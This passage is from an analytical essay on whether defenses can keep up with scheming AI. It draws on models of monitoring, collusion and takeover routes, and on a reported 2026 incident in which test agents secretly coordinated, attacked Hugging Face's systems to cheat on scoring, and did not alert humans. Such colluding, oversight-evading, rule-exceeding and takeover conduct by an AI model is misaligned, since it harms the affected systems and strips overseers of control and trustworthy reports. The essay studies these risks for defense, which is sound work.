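Christiano is mainly interested in how the assumption could fail. The most obvious way is that making an AI trustworthy is expensive or reduces its performance, which leaves the groups of people less effective than the unaligned AI. A small difference can take a long time to matter when the AI starts with so little. If its resources grew by 20% a year and everyone else's by 10%, it would need about 53 years to catch up from 1%. If its resources doubled every year and everyone else's grew by 50%, it would need about 16.

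People may also be unable to copy a strategy that they can't understand. Suppose an aligned AI works out that its company should buy a certain mineral supplier now to be safe from a threat in ten years, but it can't explain why in terms that its managers accept. It can drop the plan or go ahead without their approval. An AI that always defers to its users will lose some opportunities that an unaligned AI would take, but one that overrides them whenever it thinks it knows better is hard to distinguish from an unaligned one.

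An unaligned AI that wants something specific can choose whatever plan achieves it. People usually don't know exactly what they want in the long run, so their AIs would have to gather flexible influence, such as money and computing power, that people can use later. The assumption holds only if plans for reaching a specific goal can be converted, without much loss, into plans for gaining flexible influence. This seems plausible for building factories and less plausible for winning a war that leaves little behind.

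War is probably the most important exception to the symmetry argument, which treats influence as a fixed total to divide up. An AI could also destroy things or threaten to. Unlike people, it doesn't need clean air or food, so a strategy that ruins the environment might leave it with a larger share of a much poorer world. People can't gain anything by copying that strategy.

### One undefended domain

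A more pessimistic argument is that an attacker needs only one way in. If an AI could take over through biological weapons alone, neither excellent computer security nor skill at resisting propaganda would help. Layers of defense work well when an attack has to get through all of them, but here the attacker can choose a route that avoids most of them.

This makes equal gains more dangerous than their average effect suggests. Suppose there are five domains, each of which would be enough for a takeover, and the defenses in each have an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 41%. Then both sides get better AI, which favors defense in four domains and attack in the fifth. The chance of failure drops to 2% in each of the four and rises to 40% in the fifth. The overall chance that at least one fails is now about 45%, although failure became five times less likely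 in most domains.

The argument is weakest in its claim that success in one domain is enough for takeover. An AI that released a deadly pathogen would still need electricity, chips and someone or something to repair its servers. Until robots can do that work, killing most people could also destroy the AI. An AI might instead try to win by threatening to use a weapon, but it would then have to reveal itself and make the threat believable. Some routes to takeover therefore require success in several domains at once, and defenders can block those routes by holding just one domain.

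Even a route through a single domain usually has several stages. An AI that wanted a biological weapon would have to get away from its developers, find money and materials, and get people or machines to make it, all without anyone noticing. Its chance of success is no higher than its chance of getting through the hardest stage. Defenders also learn which domains are weakest and can move resources there, which the invented numbers above don't allow for. So the argument is a good reason to look at the worst domain instead of the average one, but it doesn't show that attackers win whenever any domain favors them.

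### Whether defenders have to play by the rules

Defenders have to obey laws that a scheming AI can ignore. An AI that has escaped could break into servers to run more copies of itself, pay people with stolen money, and lie to anyone who might help. A company's defensive AI can't legally break into someone else's server to delete the escaped copies, even if it knows where they are. If an AI takes over without breaking any laws, say by becoming indispensable to enough businesses, there may be no legal grounds for stopping it.

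Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a similarly pessimistic view in a 2022 post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) He doubts that well-behaved AIs under human supervision would be enough to protect a world like today's, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them and people might be unwilling to let their AIs take the drastic measures that would work. His argument covers scheming AIs and also other out-of-control AIs, such as one that a careless developer never tried to align.

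The law restricts defenders much less while a schemer is still on its developer's computers. A developer doesn't need a warrant to shut down its own model, read its logs or delete it. After an escape, private companies have fewer options, but police and armies have powers that companies lack. Governments can also pass new laws, though probably not within days. Defenders' legal disadvantage is likely to be worst when the AI moves fast or runs in a country whose government won't cooperate.

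Breaking the law also carries risks for a schemer, because theft and hacking leave victims who complain and give the authorities a reason to act. To avoid attention, a schemer may have to follow most laws most of the time, which removes much of its advantage until it is ready to act openly.

### What defenders start with

Defenders begin with far more people, money and computing power than a newly escaped AI. They own the data centers and power stations, and they can work together in public, hire whom they like and ask for help. Their legitimacy also makes others willing to cooperate. A bank will usually freeze an account when a government asks, while an escaped AI has to trick or bribe someone for each favor.

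These advantages raise the defenders' starting score but don't necessarily change how much each side gains from better AI. With slopes of 0.5 for the overseer and 1 for the other AI, a 200-point lead disappears after both sides gain 400 points of general ability, and an 800-point lead disappears after they gain 1,600. If the slopes favor the attacker, resources give defenders time, which is valuable if they use it to change the task, for example by limiting what AIs can access.

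Resources can help defenders more where they can cover every gap. In the software model, when the attacker finds half the flaws, a defender who matches its effort leaves 25 zero days, and one who puts in twice the effort leaves none. But much of the defenders' advantage in labor would come from AIs, and the defenders would have to correctly identify which of those AIs were on their side.

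## Whether defenders can rely on AI once some AIs scheme

Better AI helps defenders only if it works for them. A developer that seriously suspects its most capable AIs of scheming can't simply put them in charge of monitoring or ask them to repair its security. It can use weaker AIs that it trusts, but they may not be capable enough to stop a schemer. Or it can keep using AIs as capable as the schemer and accept that they may be scheming too.

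Both options weaken the defenses specifically in worlds where an AI schemes. The within-level part of the covariance can therefore be positive even if defenses would get stronger with capability in a world where every AI was trustworthy.

### Falling back on weaker AIs

Weaker AIs are easier to trust, mainly because they are worse at hiding a scheme and people can still check much of their work. But an overseer kept weak for this reason becomes less capable relative to the scheming AIs as they improve.

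In the Elo example, the overseer starts 200 points ahead of the AI it oversees and wins 76% of the time. Suppose the developer trusts nothing newer than that overseer, and the schemer gains 400 points of general ability. If the schemer's slope is 1, it also gains 400 points in the game, and the overseer wins only 24% of the time. In the game that favored defense, the schemer's slope is 0.5, so it gains 200 points and draws level, and the overseer wins 50% of the time. When the overseer also gained 400 points of general ability, it won 50% of the time in the first game and 91% in the second.

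Whether defenders can still rely on AI once some AIs scheme can reverse the sign of the correlation between scheming and defense failure. In the game that favored defense, suppose low and high capability are equally likely and differ by 400 points of general ability. AIs scheme 10% of the time at low capability and 50% at high capability. If defenders can always use their best AIs, defenses fail 24% of the time at low capability and 9% at high capability. Averaged over both levels, defenses fail 12% of the time when AIs scheme and 19% when they don't, so scheming coincides with stronger defenses.

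Suppose the defenders have to freeze their overseer whenever the strong AI schemes. At high capability, defenses then fail 50% of the time in worlds with a schemer and still only 9% in worlds without one. Across both capability levels, the freeze raises the chance of failure given scheming from 12% to 46%, while the chance without scheming stays at 19%.

About nine-tenths of the new covariance comes from within the high level. A forecaster who plotted only the average chance of failure at each level would see it rise from 24% to about 30%, and would badly underestimate how often defenses fail when an AI is scheming.

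The example assumes that the developer freezes its overseer only when there is a schemer. A more cautious developer might refuse to trust any strong AI. Defenses would then fail 46% of the time with scheming and 33% of the time without it. The correlation between scheming and failed defenses would be weaker, but only because defenses would be worse when no AI schemes. The chance that both happen would be the same.

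Assuming that the trusted AIs stop improving entirely is also extreme. The developer can run more copies of the old model, give it better tools, and have people help it. It may also learn to verify newer models, so that its trusted AIs trail the best ones by a roughly constant distance. A constant lag weakens the defense much less than a growing one. In the game that favored defense, if the trusted AIs trail by 100 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning still rises from 64% at low capability to 85% at high capability.

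### Relying on equals

The other option is to have equally capable AIs watch the schemer, but they may scheme too. Copies of one model have identical weights, so if one copy would scheme, the others probably would as well. A different model from the same developer has usually had similar training on similar data. A scheming monitor can be worse than no monitor, because its clean reports make people less careful.

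Suppose defenses always fail if the monitor sides with the schemer. Equally capable monitors still beat the frozen overseer as long as the chance that they side with the schemer is below about 45% in the game that favored defense, or about 52% in the game that favored attack. A developer with only mild suspicions therefore does better using its strong AIs than falling back on weak ones.

Much less suspicion is enough to change the sign of the correlation. The table uses the same two-level example, in which defenses fail 19% of the time without scheming.

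| What guards against a schemer at high capability | Defenses fail at high capability, given scheming | Defenses fail overall, given scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable AIs, all trustworthy | 9% | 12% |
| Equally capable AIs, 10% chance that they side with the schemer | 18% | 19% |
| Equally capable AIs, 30% chance | 36% | 34% |
| Weaker trusted AI, frozen | 50% | 46% |
| Equally capable AIs, certain to side with the schemer | 100% | 87% |

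A chance of about 9% that the monitors collude with the schemer is enough to cancel the negative correlation. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but a small chance of collusion will generally be enough where defenses improve only modestly with capability.

A developer can also combine the two options by having a weaker trusted AI check a stronger monitor's work. It can also stage misbehavior to see whether the monitor reports it. A scheming monitor that can't tell staged cases from real ones has to report both or risk exposure. These tests become less reliable as AIs get better at recognizing them.

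### The sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the use of AI labor to help humanity handle the alignment problem "AI for AI safety". In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that this labor may be essential if AI starts to speed up AI development. Human safety researchers are few and slow, and they will probably run out of time if all safety work has to wait for them while AIs make AI more capable.

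The plan depends on what he calls a sweet spot, a range of capability in which AIs can do a great deal of useful safety work but can't disempower humanity. The AIs can be untrustworthy, and even want to take over, as long as they would fail. The range depends on the defenses as well as the AIs. Better security raises the top of the range, and better ways of getting honest work out of an unreliable AI lower the bottom.

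Carlsmith argues that useful AIs will exist before uncontrollable ones. An AI that took over would eventually have to align its own successors, so he expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. Somebody will therefore probably have AIs that can do this research for at least some time before control is lost. But that time could be as short as a week, and AIs able to do the research might not do it honestly.

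He also discusses a view he calls "if science then scheming", which holds that any AI able to do serious science as well as the best people would scheme by default. One reason to believe it is that such science might require an AI to plan toward long-term goals and understand its own situation well. Another is that an AI doing such demanding work might start to reflect on what it wants and notice that this differs from what people want. If either is right, the useful AIs would also be schemers.

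Carlsmith sees three ways to proceed anyway. The first is to use AIs that don't scheme. An AI can contribute to alignment research through limited, short-term tasks without caring about any long-term outcome, much as a lab technician can do good work on a cancer drug without thinking about cancer. The second is to detect and prevent scheming, with weaker AIs helping to develop the methods. The third is to get alignment research from AIs that may well be scheming.

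The third way requires a developer to check the AIs' work well enough to catch sabotage, keep them from holding back their best work, and close off their other options, such as escaping or manipulating staff. Carlsmith thinks this prospect should scare us. He thinks a developer heading toward it should first look for another plan, such as slowing down, and that any attempt should be temporary.

How far defenders could rely on AI for research depends on the kind of research. Some research can be judged by a score, and Chen and colleagues' agents did well partly because they had scores to improve. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of doing so because a wrong theory eventually makes wrong predictions. Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out which dangers to prepare for or whether a safety argument is sound,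 where people can only think and argue. A schemer could steer such work in a bad direction without making an identifiable error.

He hopes to use the experimental work to make the conceptual work safer. Huge amounts of automated research could test oversight methods, examine models' internals and study how scheming starts, and the results would help people decide how far to trust AIs on questions nobody can check. He expects conceptual work to matter on the way to safe superintelligence, but is cautiously optimistic that the first trustworthy automated researchers won't require major conceptual advances. If they do, the developer will have to rely on the AIs it trusts least for the work that is hardest to check.

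### Whether the sweet spot exists

In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, Rogero (2025) objects that there may be no range of capability in which AIs can solve alignment but are not yet dangerous. He is responding to Greenblatt's scenario, in which AIs better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy do the safety work in place of humans. Rogero thinks that AIs this capable could perhaps take over the world, given how fast and how widely they run. He is more than 90% confident that any AI smart enough to solve alignment for us would be smart enough to wonder why it should.

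His argument is based on how an AI handles tradeoffs. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI can't ask a person about every one of them. To do good research alone, it has to be good at working out what competing goals imply overall. If an AI with that skill spends years of subjective time thinking about the motives of AIs, it will apply the skill to its own motives. If they differ from what its developers want, it will find out.

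Rogero thinks a weaker AI wouldn't solve the problem because it would get stuck, lead nowhere, or be confidently wrong, as people might be. He also expects companies to pass through any level of capability that is both useful and safe without stopping, on their way to more capable systems. He gives a 2% chance that they could find such a level and stay there.

The 2% is for a stricter version of the sweet spot than Carlsmith's, in which an AI can solve alignment but fails to notice and act on its own misalignment. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Rogero that he assumes misaligned AIs know they are misaligned, and looks for ways to get useful work from them regardless. Carlsmith's third way makes the same assumption. For these plans, the sweet spot ends where an AI could beat the precautions around it, which may be well above the point where it understands its own motives.

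Greenblatt concedes more in his reply. He agrees that the AIs he described would be a serious threat, would be hard to control while doing useful work, and would often come to understand their own values. He doesn't claim that AIs too weak to rebel could do all safety research. If people handed all of it to misaligned AIs, those AIs could take over almost by definition. But he thinks controlled AIs could do a lot of work without a full handover, and people could use that work to align the next, more capable AIs.

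Greenblatt's hope for full automation depends on AIs that aren't scheming, whereas Rogero assumes they will have misaligned goals. Greenblatt thinks AIs about as capable as top experts are reasonably likely not to scheme by default, even once they understand their options, and that effort can improve the odds. Rogero replies that developers can train AIs to be competent but have no way to give them particular goals, whether the AIs are weak or strong.

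Rogero and Greenblatt also disagree about how much alignment is enough. Rogero thinks partial alignment makes a powerful AI essentially no safer until the problem is nearly solved, because any remaining difference in goals gives the AI a reason to seize control. Greenblatt requires only that the AI reliably pursue its developers' aims while doing safety research, and keep doing so after it has thought about its own motives, which is a weaker condition than agreeing with all human values.

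How far defenders can rely on AI also depends on the kind of problem they need it to solve. Simon Lermen, another commenter on the post, compares alignment to digging at a site where sand may lie over bedrock. If the site is all sand, a very large number of competent AI workers can clear it. If there is bedrock, meaning parts of the problem that need a genius-level breakthrough, those workers will clear only the sand, and an AI capable of the breakthrough is much more likely to be beyond control.

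The way developers reach the range could also make it short. Safety research needs sound judgment on messy questions that no test can settle, and so does research on making AI more capable. Efforts to give AIs this judgment early might therefore speed up all AI development and leave less time to use the AIs safely.

### When to hand over the work

If AIs become better than people at most safety work, developers will be under pressure to stop checking the AIs' work and defer to them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. Little would then stop a scheming AI.

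Redwood Research therefore sets conditions for handing safety work over to AIs. The AIs must not be scheming. They must be aligned and competent even on confusing, open-ended work that nobody can check well, which requires good judgment as well as intelligence. They should also be only slightly more capable than the handover requires, and probably not qualitatively more capable than the best human experts. Such AIs could still work perhaps more than thirty times as fast as people.

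The third condition exists because weaker AIs are safer, but an AI that is too weak will do the job badly. Redwood Research says the best capability level depends on how quickly the risk of bad work falls and the risk from scheming rises as capability increases, and that both rates are probably hard to estimate even at the time.

The first AIs don't have to be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors wiser and more trustworthy than themselves. Redwood Research calls the set of starting points that would lead to this the "Basin of Good Deference". Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. If the AIs start inside it and have perhaps a month's lead over other dangers, Redwood tentatively puts the chance that they manage the remaining risks at above 90%.

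That figure does not help a developer who has discovered scheming, because the post mostly assumes that scheming has already been dealt with, though it acknowledges that this is a large part of the difficulty. Redwood Research also describes partial deference, in which developers trust AIs with some tasks and keep strict controls on the rest. A developer with doubts about its best AIs would probably defer to them only partially, leaving the most dangerous tasks to a weaker model or a person.

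### Why the schemers that last may be the ones defenses miss

A writer on the forum LessWrong who goes by Strawberry Calm argues that scheming won't last long once developers catch it, because they can stop using the AI, train the scheming out of it, or show it that it has been caught, which makes scheming less attractive. Lasting scheming should therefore appear at roughly the capability level where it can succeed.

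Strong defenses remove more schemers, so lasting scheming is positively correlated with weak defenses even if scheming starts for reasons unrelated to the defenses. Suppose that 30% of AIs at some capability level begin to scheme, whatever world they are in. In half of all worlds, strong defenses catch and remove 90% of the schemers. In the other half, weak defenses catch and remove 20%. Lasting schemers then make up 3% of these AIs in worlds with strong defenses and 24% in worlds with weak ones. Someone who learned only that an AI had begun to scheme would put the chance of weak defenses at 50%, but would raise it to 89% on learning that the AI had not been caught.

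The argument assumes that developers act on the scheming they find and that their attempts to remove it work. Training against scheming could teach an AI to hide it, as may have happened when OpenAI's o3 stopped writing about being watched. An AI that hides its scheming may still be unable to overpower anyone, so if schemers persist, detection has failed but the other defenses may still hold.

Strawberry Calm puts the chance that scheming ever arises naturally at 56%. If it does, there is an 18% chance that it first appears in the next generation of models, 37% at the professional level (about the 100,000th-best person), 35% at the level of the best human, and 10% above that. The post calls the next generation "GPT-6", by which it means a model with a million times the effective computing power of 2025 models, expected in about 2029, rather than the product OpenAI released under that name.

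The estimates depend heavily on how careful the developer is. The post adapts a scale from Greenblatt that runs from Plan A, with ten years of lead time and international coordination, to Plan E, with essentially nobody at the company taking safety seriously. In the table, the percentage for each level is the chance that scheming first appears there, given that it hasn't appeared at an earlier level. The last column gives the result of multiplying these out.

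| Developer | Probability of this kind of developer | Next generation | Professional | Best human | Superhuman | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few months' lead, spent on safety (Plans A to C) | 40% | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 10 to 30 safety-minded staff with no wider support (Plan D) | 45% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 12% | 61% |
| Essentially nobody (Plan E) | 15% | 18% | 50% | 70% | 12% | 89% |

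The post's figures are slightly inconsistent. Recalculating from the table gives 52% overall, mainly because 16% of worlds would first see scheming at the level of the best human, rather than the 19% the post reports. The author says the inputs come from intuition, so a difference of a few points hardly matters.

Early on, careful developers do better because they monitor what the AI writes, its internal activity and its tool use. They also try to keep it from learning how its training and monitoring work, so a weak AI that wanted to scheme would have to work that out for itself. At higher capability levels, careful developers benefit from the trustworthy AIs they already have, which do safety research and help monitor the next model. At the superhuman level, the risk is low even for careless developers, because their best AIs so far have not been schemers and can protect the developer's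 interests despite its leaders' mistakes.

These estimates show how strong a common cause carelessness could be at a fixed level of capability. At the professional level, Plans D and E make up 56% of the worlds that reach it without earlier scheming, but 80% of those where scheming then appears. This also explains why the post's schemers tend to be weak. If scheming has arisen, the developer is more likely to be a careless one, and careless developers' AIs scheme early.

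The post gives two reasons to expect scheming in one generation of AIs to continue into the next. Whatever caused it may still be present, and the earlier schemers can sabotage the training of their successors. If developers don't notice the first schemer, they could lose several generations of potential defenders.

### Whether copies of one AI act together

The best evidence on whether equally capable AIs would side with one another comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About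 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, but they cooperated more readily than that proportion suggests. Many of the others weren't active during the attack, and at its height more than 90% of the agents in contact with one another were taking part. Most seem to have joined hoping to learn how the test scored them, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

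The investigators found one agent that refused to participate because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen access. A third blocked another agent's proposal to email a real person, and the other agent obeyed. Otherwise, ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although many recognized that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

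This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that copies of an AI would report one another. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the attempt. Two different models also worked together, but both came from OpenAI, so the incident provides little evidence about how AIs from rival companies would behave.

But no agent in the incident was assigned to watch the others. The agents said they stayed silent mainly because reporting wasn't their task and they saw no easy way to do it, whereas a monitor has both the task and the means to report. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of what happened. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. The incident therefore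 shows that copies can act together against the rules, but not that schemers with long-term plans would.

The incident also doesn't support the idea that developers quickly remove the misbehavior they could find. Researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, though it is unclear when OpenAI realized this.

The investigation depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an attacker had submitted malicious code under a misleading description.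 The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught them. They also judged that people couldn't have done the work in the time available.

### One schemer among many aligned AIs

In the opposite case, one AI schemes and many equally capable AIs are aligned. This could happen if one company made a mistake in training that its rivals didn't. The defenders then get the full benefit of better AI, and in the two-level example scheming coincides with strong defenses. The symmetry argument that Christiano discusses also applies, and the schemer starts with only a small share of the world's resources.

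Having many aligned AIs also helps when a developer doesn't know which one is the schemer. Suppose there are ten differently trained AIs and exactly one schemes. If two of them monitor everything, at least one honest monitor can always raise the alarm. If the ten are copies of one model, either all of them scheme or none do, so the second monitor adds nothing. An honest monitor also has to persuade people, who may hear a confident denial from the other one.

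An isolated schemer may still be dangerous, because some tasks favor attackers and a company may fail to use its aligned AIs. But an AI that expects to face many capable opponents has less to gain from scheming, so fewer AIs may scheme.

Which case is closer to reality depends first on what causes scheming. If it comes from capability itself ("if science then scheming"), or from training methods that all the leading companies use, equally capable AIs will tend to all be schemers. If it comes from an accident in one training run, only the AI from that run will scheme. Companies share many methods, so whether one company's AI schemes is unlikely to be fully independent of whether the others' do. But companies differ in how much they train on long tasks, how they try to shape their models' character and how carefully they check the results.

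It also matters whether schemers cooperate. Copies of one model have the same goals, if those goals are stable, and can expect to gain from one another's success. Schemers from different companies may want different things. They could agree to share power, but each could also report the other to humans in return for better treatment. Developers could offer rewards for such reports.

Finally, the defenders have to know that the other AIs are aligned. If a company finds that one model was scheming and has no way to clear the rest, it may withdraw all of them and go back to an older one. Its defenses would then be as weak as if every strong AI had schemed, even though nearly all of them were aligned. A reliable test for scheming would help most in this situation, because the company could then use its strongest defenders again. In the meantime, it could keep using the suspect models for work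 that people can check themselves, such as finding a security flaw and showing that it is real.

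## A simulation of cooperative and uncooperative AI labor

Most developers will probably face something between one schemer among aligned AIs and a workforce made up entirely of schemers. Some of their AIs' work will make the next generation easier to oversee, and some will make it harder. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of how that mix might change as AIs do more of the work of building AI. David Johnston, the main author, chose the structure and most of the assumptions, and AIs did the derivations and programming.

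### Two pools of labor

The model covers only the labor that goes into building future AI. Human labor stays constant, while AI labor keeps growing. EleutherAI splits the AI labor into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Work counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it as misbehavior and it tends to make later AIs uncooperative too. Work is classified by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

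Uncooperative AI labor includes more than scheming. An AI that fakes test results to finish a job sooner is uncooperative if its successors inherit the habit, even if it has no interest in power.

New uncooperative labor arises in two ways. The first, which EleutherAI calls leakage, happens when people or cooperative AIs try to build a good successor but accidentally build in bad behavior. The second is self-propagation, in which uncooperative AIs pass on their own traits. This might happen deliberately, through poisoned training data, or because each new training process copies a lot from the last one.

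Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labor, and let h be the amount of human labor for each unit of AI labor. Then

new uncooperative work = (1 − R) × [k × (1 − u + h) + r × u]

Here k is the leakage rate, the fraction of human and cooperative effort that accidentally produces uncooperative work. The rate of self-propagation is r, and r = 1 means uncooperative labor reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labor. R is the share of misbehavior that developers have found and know how to fix. EleutherAI assumes that 70% of the work developers intercept is lost, as when a filter blocks an AI's output, and that the rest returns to the cooperative pool, as when developers retrain a model. The share u then drifts toward the uncooperative fraction of all new work.

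### Monitoring and evasion

R depends on a contest between two stocks. The stock m consists of the monitors, audits and corrected training data that cover known kinds of misbehavior. The stock e consists of everything that lets misbehavior escape them. The share of misbehavior that developers observe is

O = m / (m + e)

Repairs lag behind observation. In the long run, R = O × ρ / (1 + ρ), where R is the amount developers have fixed, O is the amount they observe, and ρ is the speed of repair. At EleutherAI's central value of ρ = 1.27, developers have fixed 56% of what they observe.

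People and cooperative AIs build m. The evasion stock changes according to

e′ = c₀ + a × c_m × u / F − e

The model measures time by growth in AI labor instead of in years, so e′ is the change in e as AI labor grows by a factor of about 2.7. The passive part, c₀, represents how monitoring gets harder as AIs take on larger and stranger jobs, even if none of them is trying to hide. The second term is active evasion by uncooperative AIs, where c_m is the productivity of labor at building monitoring, and a is how much evasion a unit of uncooperative labor produces relative to the monitoring a unit of cooperative labor produces. F is total new production, which is close to 1 once AIs do nearly all the work. The final −e is there because old evasion methods matter less as the operation grows.

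The ratio a includes effort as well as skill. If uncooperative AIs spend half their capacity on hiding and cooperative ones spend a tenth of theirs on monitoring, a is 5 even if the two tasks are equally hard.

### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share u at the start | 5% | Developers see misbehavior in about 2.5% of tasks, and EleutherAI guesses that they see half of it |
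| Observed share O at the start | 50% | In tests, monitors catch 30% to 90% of hidden side tasks |
| Leakage k | 0.062 | The value that would keep u near 5% today |
| Self-propagation r | 1 | No direct evidence |
| Evasion against monitoring a | 2 | A guess that uncooperative AIs would try harder |
| Speed of repair ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehavior halves in about four months, while AI labor doubles in about five |
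| Human labor h at the start | 5 | A guess that AI speeds up developers by 20% |

The 2.5% is a rough average. OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in 4.8% of o3 use and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking use. In Google DeepMind's audits, Gemini models sabotaged 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but the rate fell below 1% in more natural scenarios.

EleutherAI has little evidence for its value of r. It argues that both pools are doing the same kind of thing, and it cites the strategy-stealing assumption that Christiano discusses. It also has no strong reason for setting a = 2 and says that 10 would be hard to rule out.

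### From 5% to 25%

With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles near 25%. The table shows why, using figures per 100 units of AI labor that follow from EleutherAI's equations.

| | At the start | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Human labor | 500 | 0 |
| Cooperative AI labor | 95 | 75 |
| Uncooperative AI labor | 5 | 25 |
| Uncooperative work from leakage | 37 | 5 |
| Uncooperative work from self-propagation | 5 | 25 |
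| Share that developers intercept | 28% | 19% |
| Uncooperative fraction of all new work | 5% | 25% |

At the start, almost all uncooperative work is leakage, and most of that comes from people. But people also do much cooperative work, which keeps the uncooperative share down. If the people were removed and nothing else changed, the same 5 units of uncooperative labor would make 8% of the workforce's new output uncooperative, and the share would start to climb. EleutherAI therefore expects the trend in misbehavior to bend upward as AIs take over work from people, even if alignment gets no harder.

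On the central path, the uncooperative share rises slowly. AI labor matches human labor after about a year, a point that EleutherAI calls parity. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity and 20% more than five years after parity. EleutherAI treats 10% as the start of high risk, though it says the exact line is arbitrary. The share rose faster in most of the failing worlds that EleutherAI sampled at random from its ranges. Among those that ended above 20%, half had crossed that level within about 1.4 years of parity and a quarter within five months.

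Parity may be nearer than EleutherAI assumes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably with help from its internal AIs. If AI labor explained the whole increase, Anthropic would already be roughly at parity, but more computing power and staff presumably explain some of it. Earlier parity would make the climb happen sooner but wouldn't change where it ends, because the starting amount of human labor doesn't affect the long run.

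### How easily the result changes

| Change from the central values | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| Leakage halved | just under 10% |
| Self-propagation 30% weaker | about 10% |
| Monitoring three times as productive | just under 10% |
| Repair six times as fast | about 10% |
| Self-propagation 3% stronger | about 35% |
| Self-propagation 4% stronger | takeover |

"Takeover" here means that the uncooperative share of AI labor goes to 100%. Developers can fix only what they have observed, so even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%.

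EleutherAI reports that the uncooperative share stays below 10% if a is less than 0.7, the point at which monitoring has an advantage over evasion of only about 1.4 to 1. It also describes the threshold as a monitoring advantage of "about 3x over evasion", which seems to conflict with this because it would mean that a is about 0.33. The threshold is 0.7, and three is roughly the factor by which a must fall from its central value of 2 to reach it.

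Passive evasion also has to become three times weaker relative to monitoring. If only a falls to 0.7, the share still settles near 20%, because most of the difficulty comes from the growing complexity of AI work. EleutherAI concludes that developers should spend about three times as much on monitoring, because this helps against both.

The 4% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the share rises very slowly just past the tipping point. In EleutherAI's equations, takeover then needs well over a hundred doublings of AI labor, or more than forty years at the assumed pace. EleutherAI runs its sampled worlds until AI labor has grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁵, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A small change in self-propagation can therefore decide the model's final state while making little difference for decades. A 20% or 30% change, which is within EleutherAI's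 range, would matter much sooner.

### How the feedback ties scheming to weak defenses

When the share of uncooperative AIs grows, fewer AIs build monitoring and more build ways to evade it. Developers then catch less misbehavior, so the uncooperative share grows further. O falls from 50% at the start to 34% in the long run.

If the feedback were removed, so that developers always intercepted 28% of uncooperative work, the share would settle near 16% instead of 25%. Making self-propagation 4% stronger would raise the share only to about 17%, and no rate of self-propagation could push it past 90%. Takeover is therefore possible in the model only because weaker oversight also deprives developers of the tools they would need to restore it.

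This makes uncooperative AI and weak defenses positively correlated even among worlds where AI is equally capable, so the within-level covariance is positive. If leakage is half the central estimate, the uncooperative share settles near 10% and developers observe 43% of misbehavior. At the central estimate, the share is 25% and they observe 34%. Monitoring is equally productive in both worlds, but more of the AIs in the second work against it. A forecaster who doesn't know the leakage rate should therefore expect more uncooperative AI and weaker defenses to occur together.

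The model is less informative about whether stronger AI helps defenders overall. EleutherAI assumes that if cooperative AIs did nearly all the work, developers would keep observing about half of all misbehavior however capable AI became. It has no direct evidence for this, but reasons that AI development has gone on long enough for monitoring and complexity to have reached a balance.

If aligned AIs could raise that figure to 80%, with the other values unchanged, the uncooperative share would settle near 11%. If the figure fell to 30%, uncooperative AIs would take over. EleutherAI's random samples of the figure range from 5% to 95%, so they include worlds in which AI helps defenders a great deal and worlds in which defenders can detect very little.

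The feedback may also affect defenders sooner than the model implies. At the start of the central run, people do more than four-fifths of the work of building monitoring. But Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff read about 50 of them. Although people still design the monitors, the quality of this oversight already depends heavily on AIs.

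### What developers could learn by watching

EleutherAI asked whether developers could tell from observed misbehavior, O × u, which path they were on. On the central path, observed misbehavior starts at 2.5% and rises to about 8%. Over the whole sample, 35% of worlds end well (the uncooperative share stays below 10% in the long run).

| When developers check | Chance of ending well if observed misbehavior is no higher than today | Chance if it is higher |
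|---|---|---|
| AI labor equals human labor | 60% | 29% |
| AI labor is five times human labor | 79% | 22% |

The signal works because new uncooperative AIs misbehave before they have had time to develop new ways to hide it. Developers therefore usually see part of the increase.

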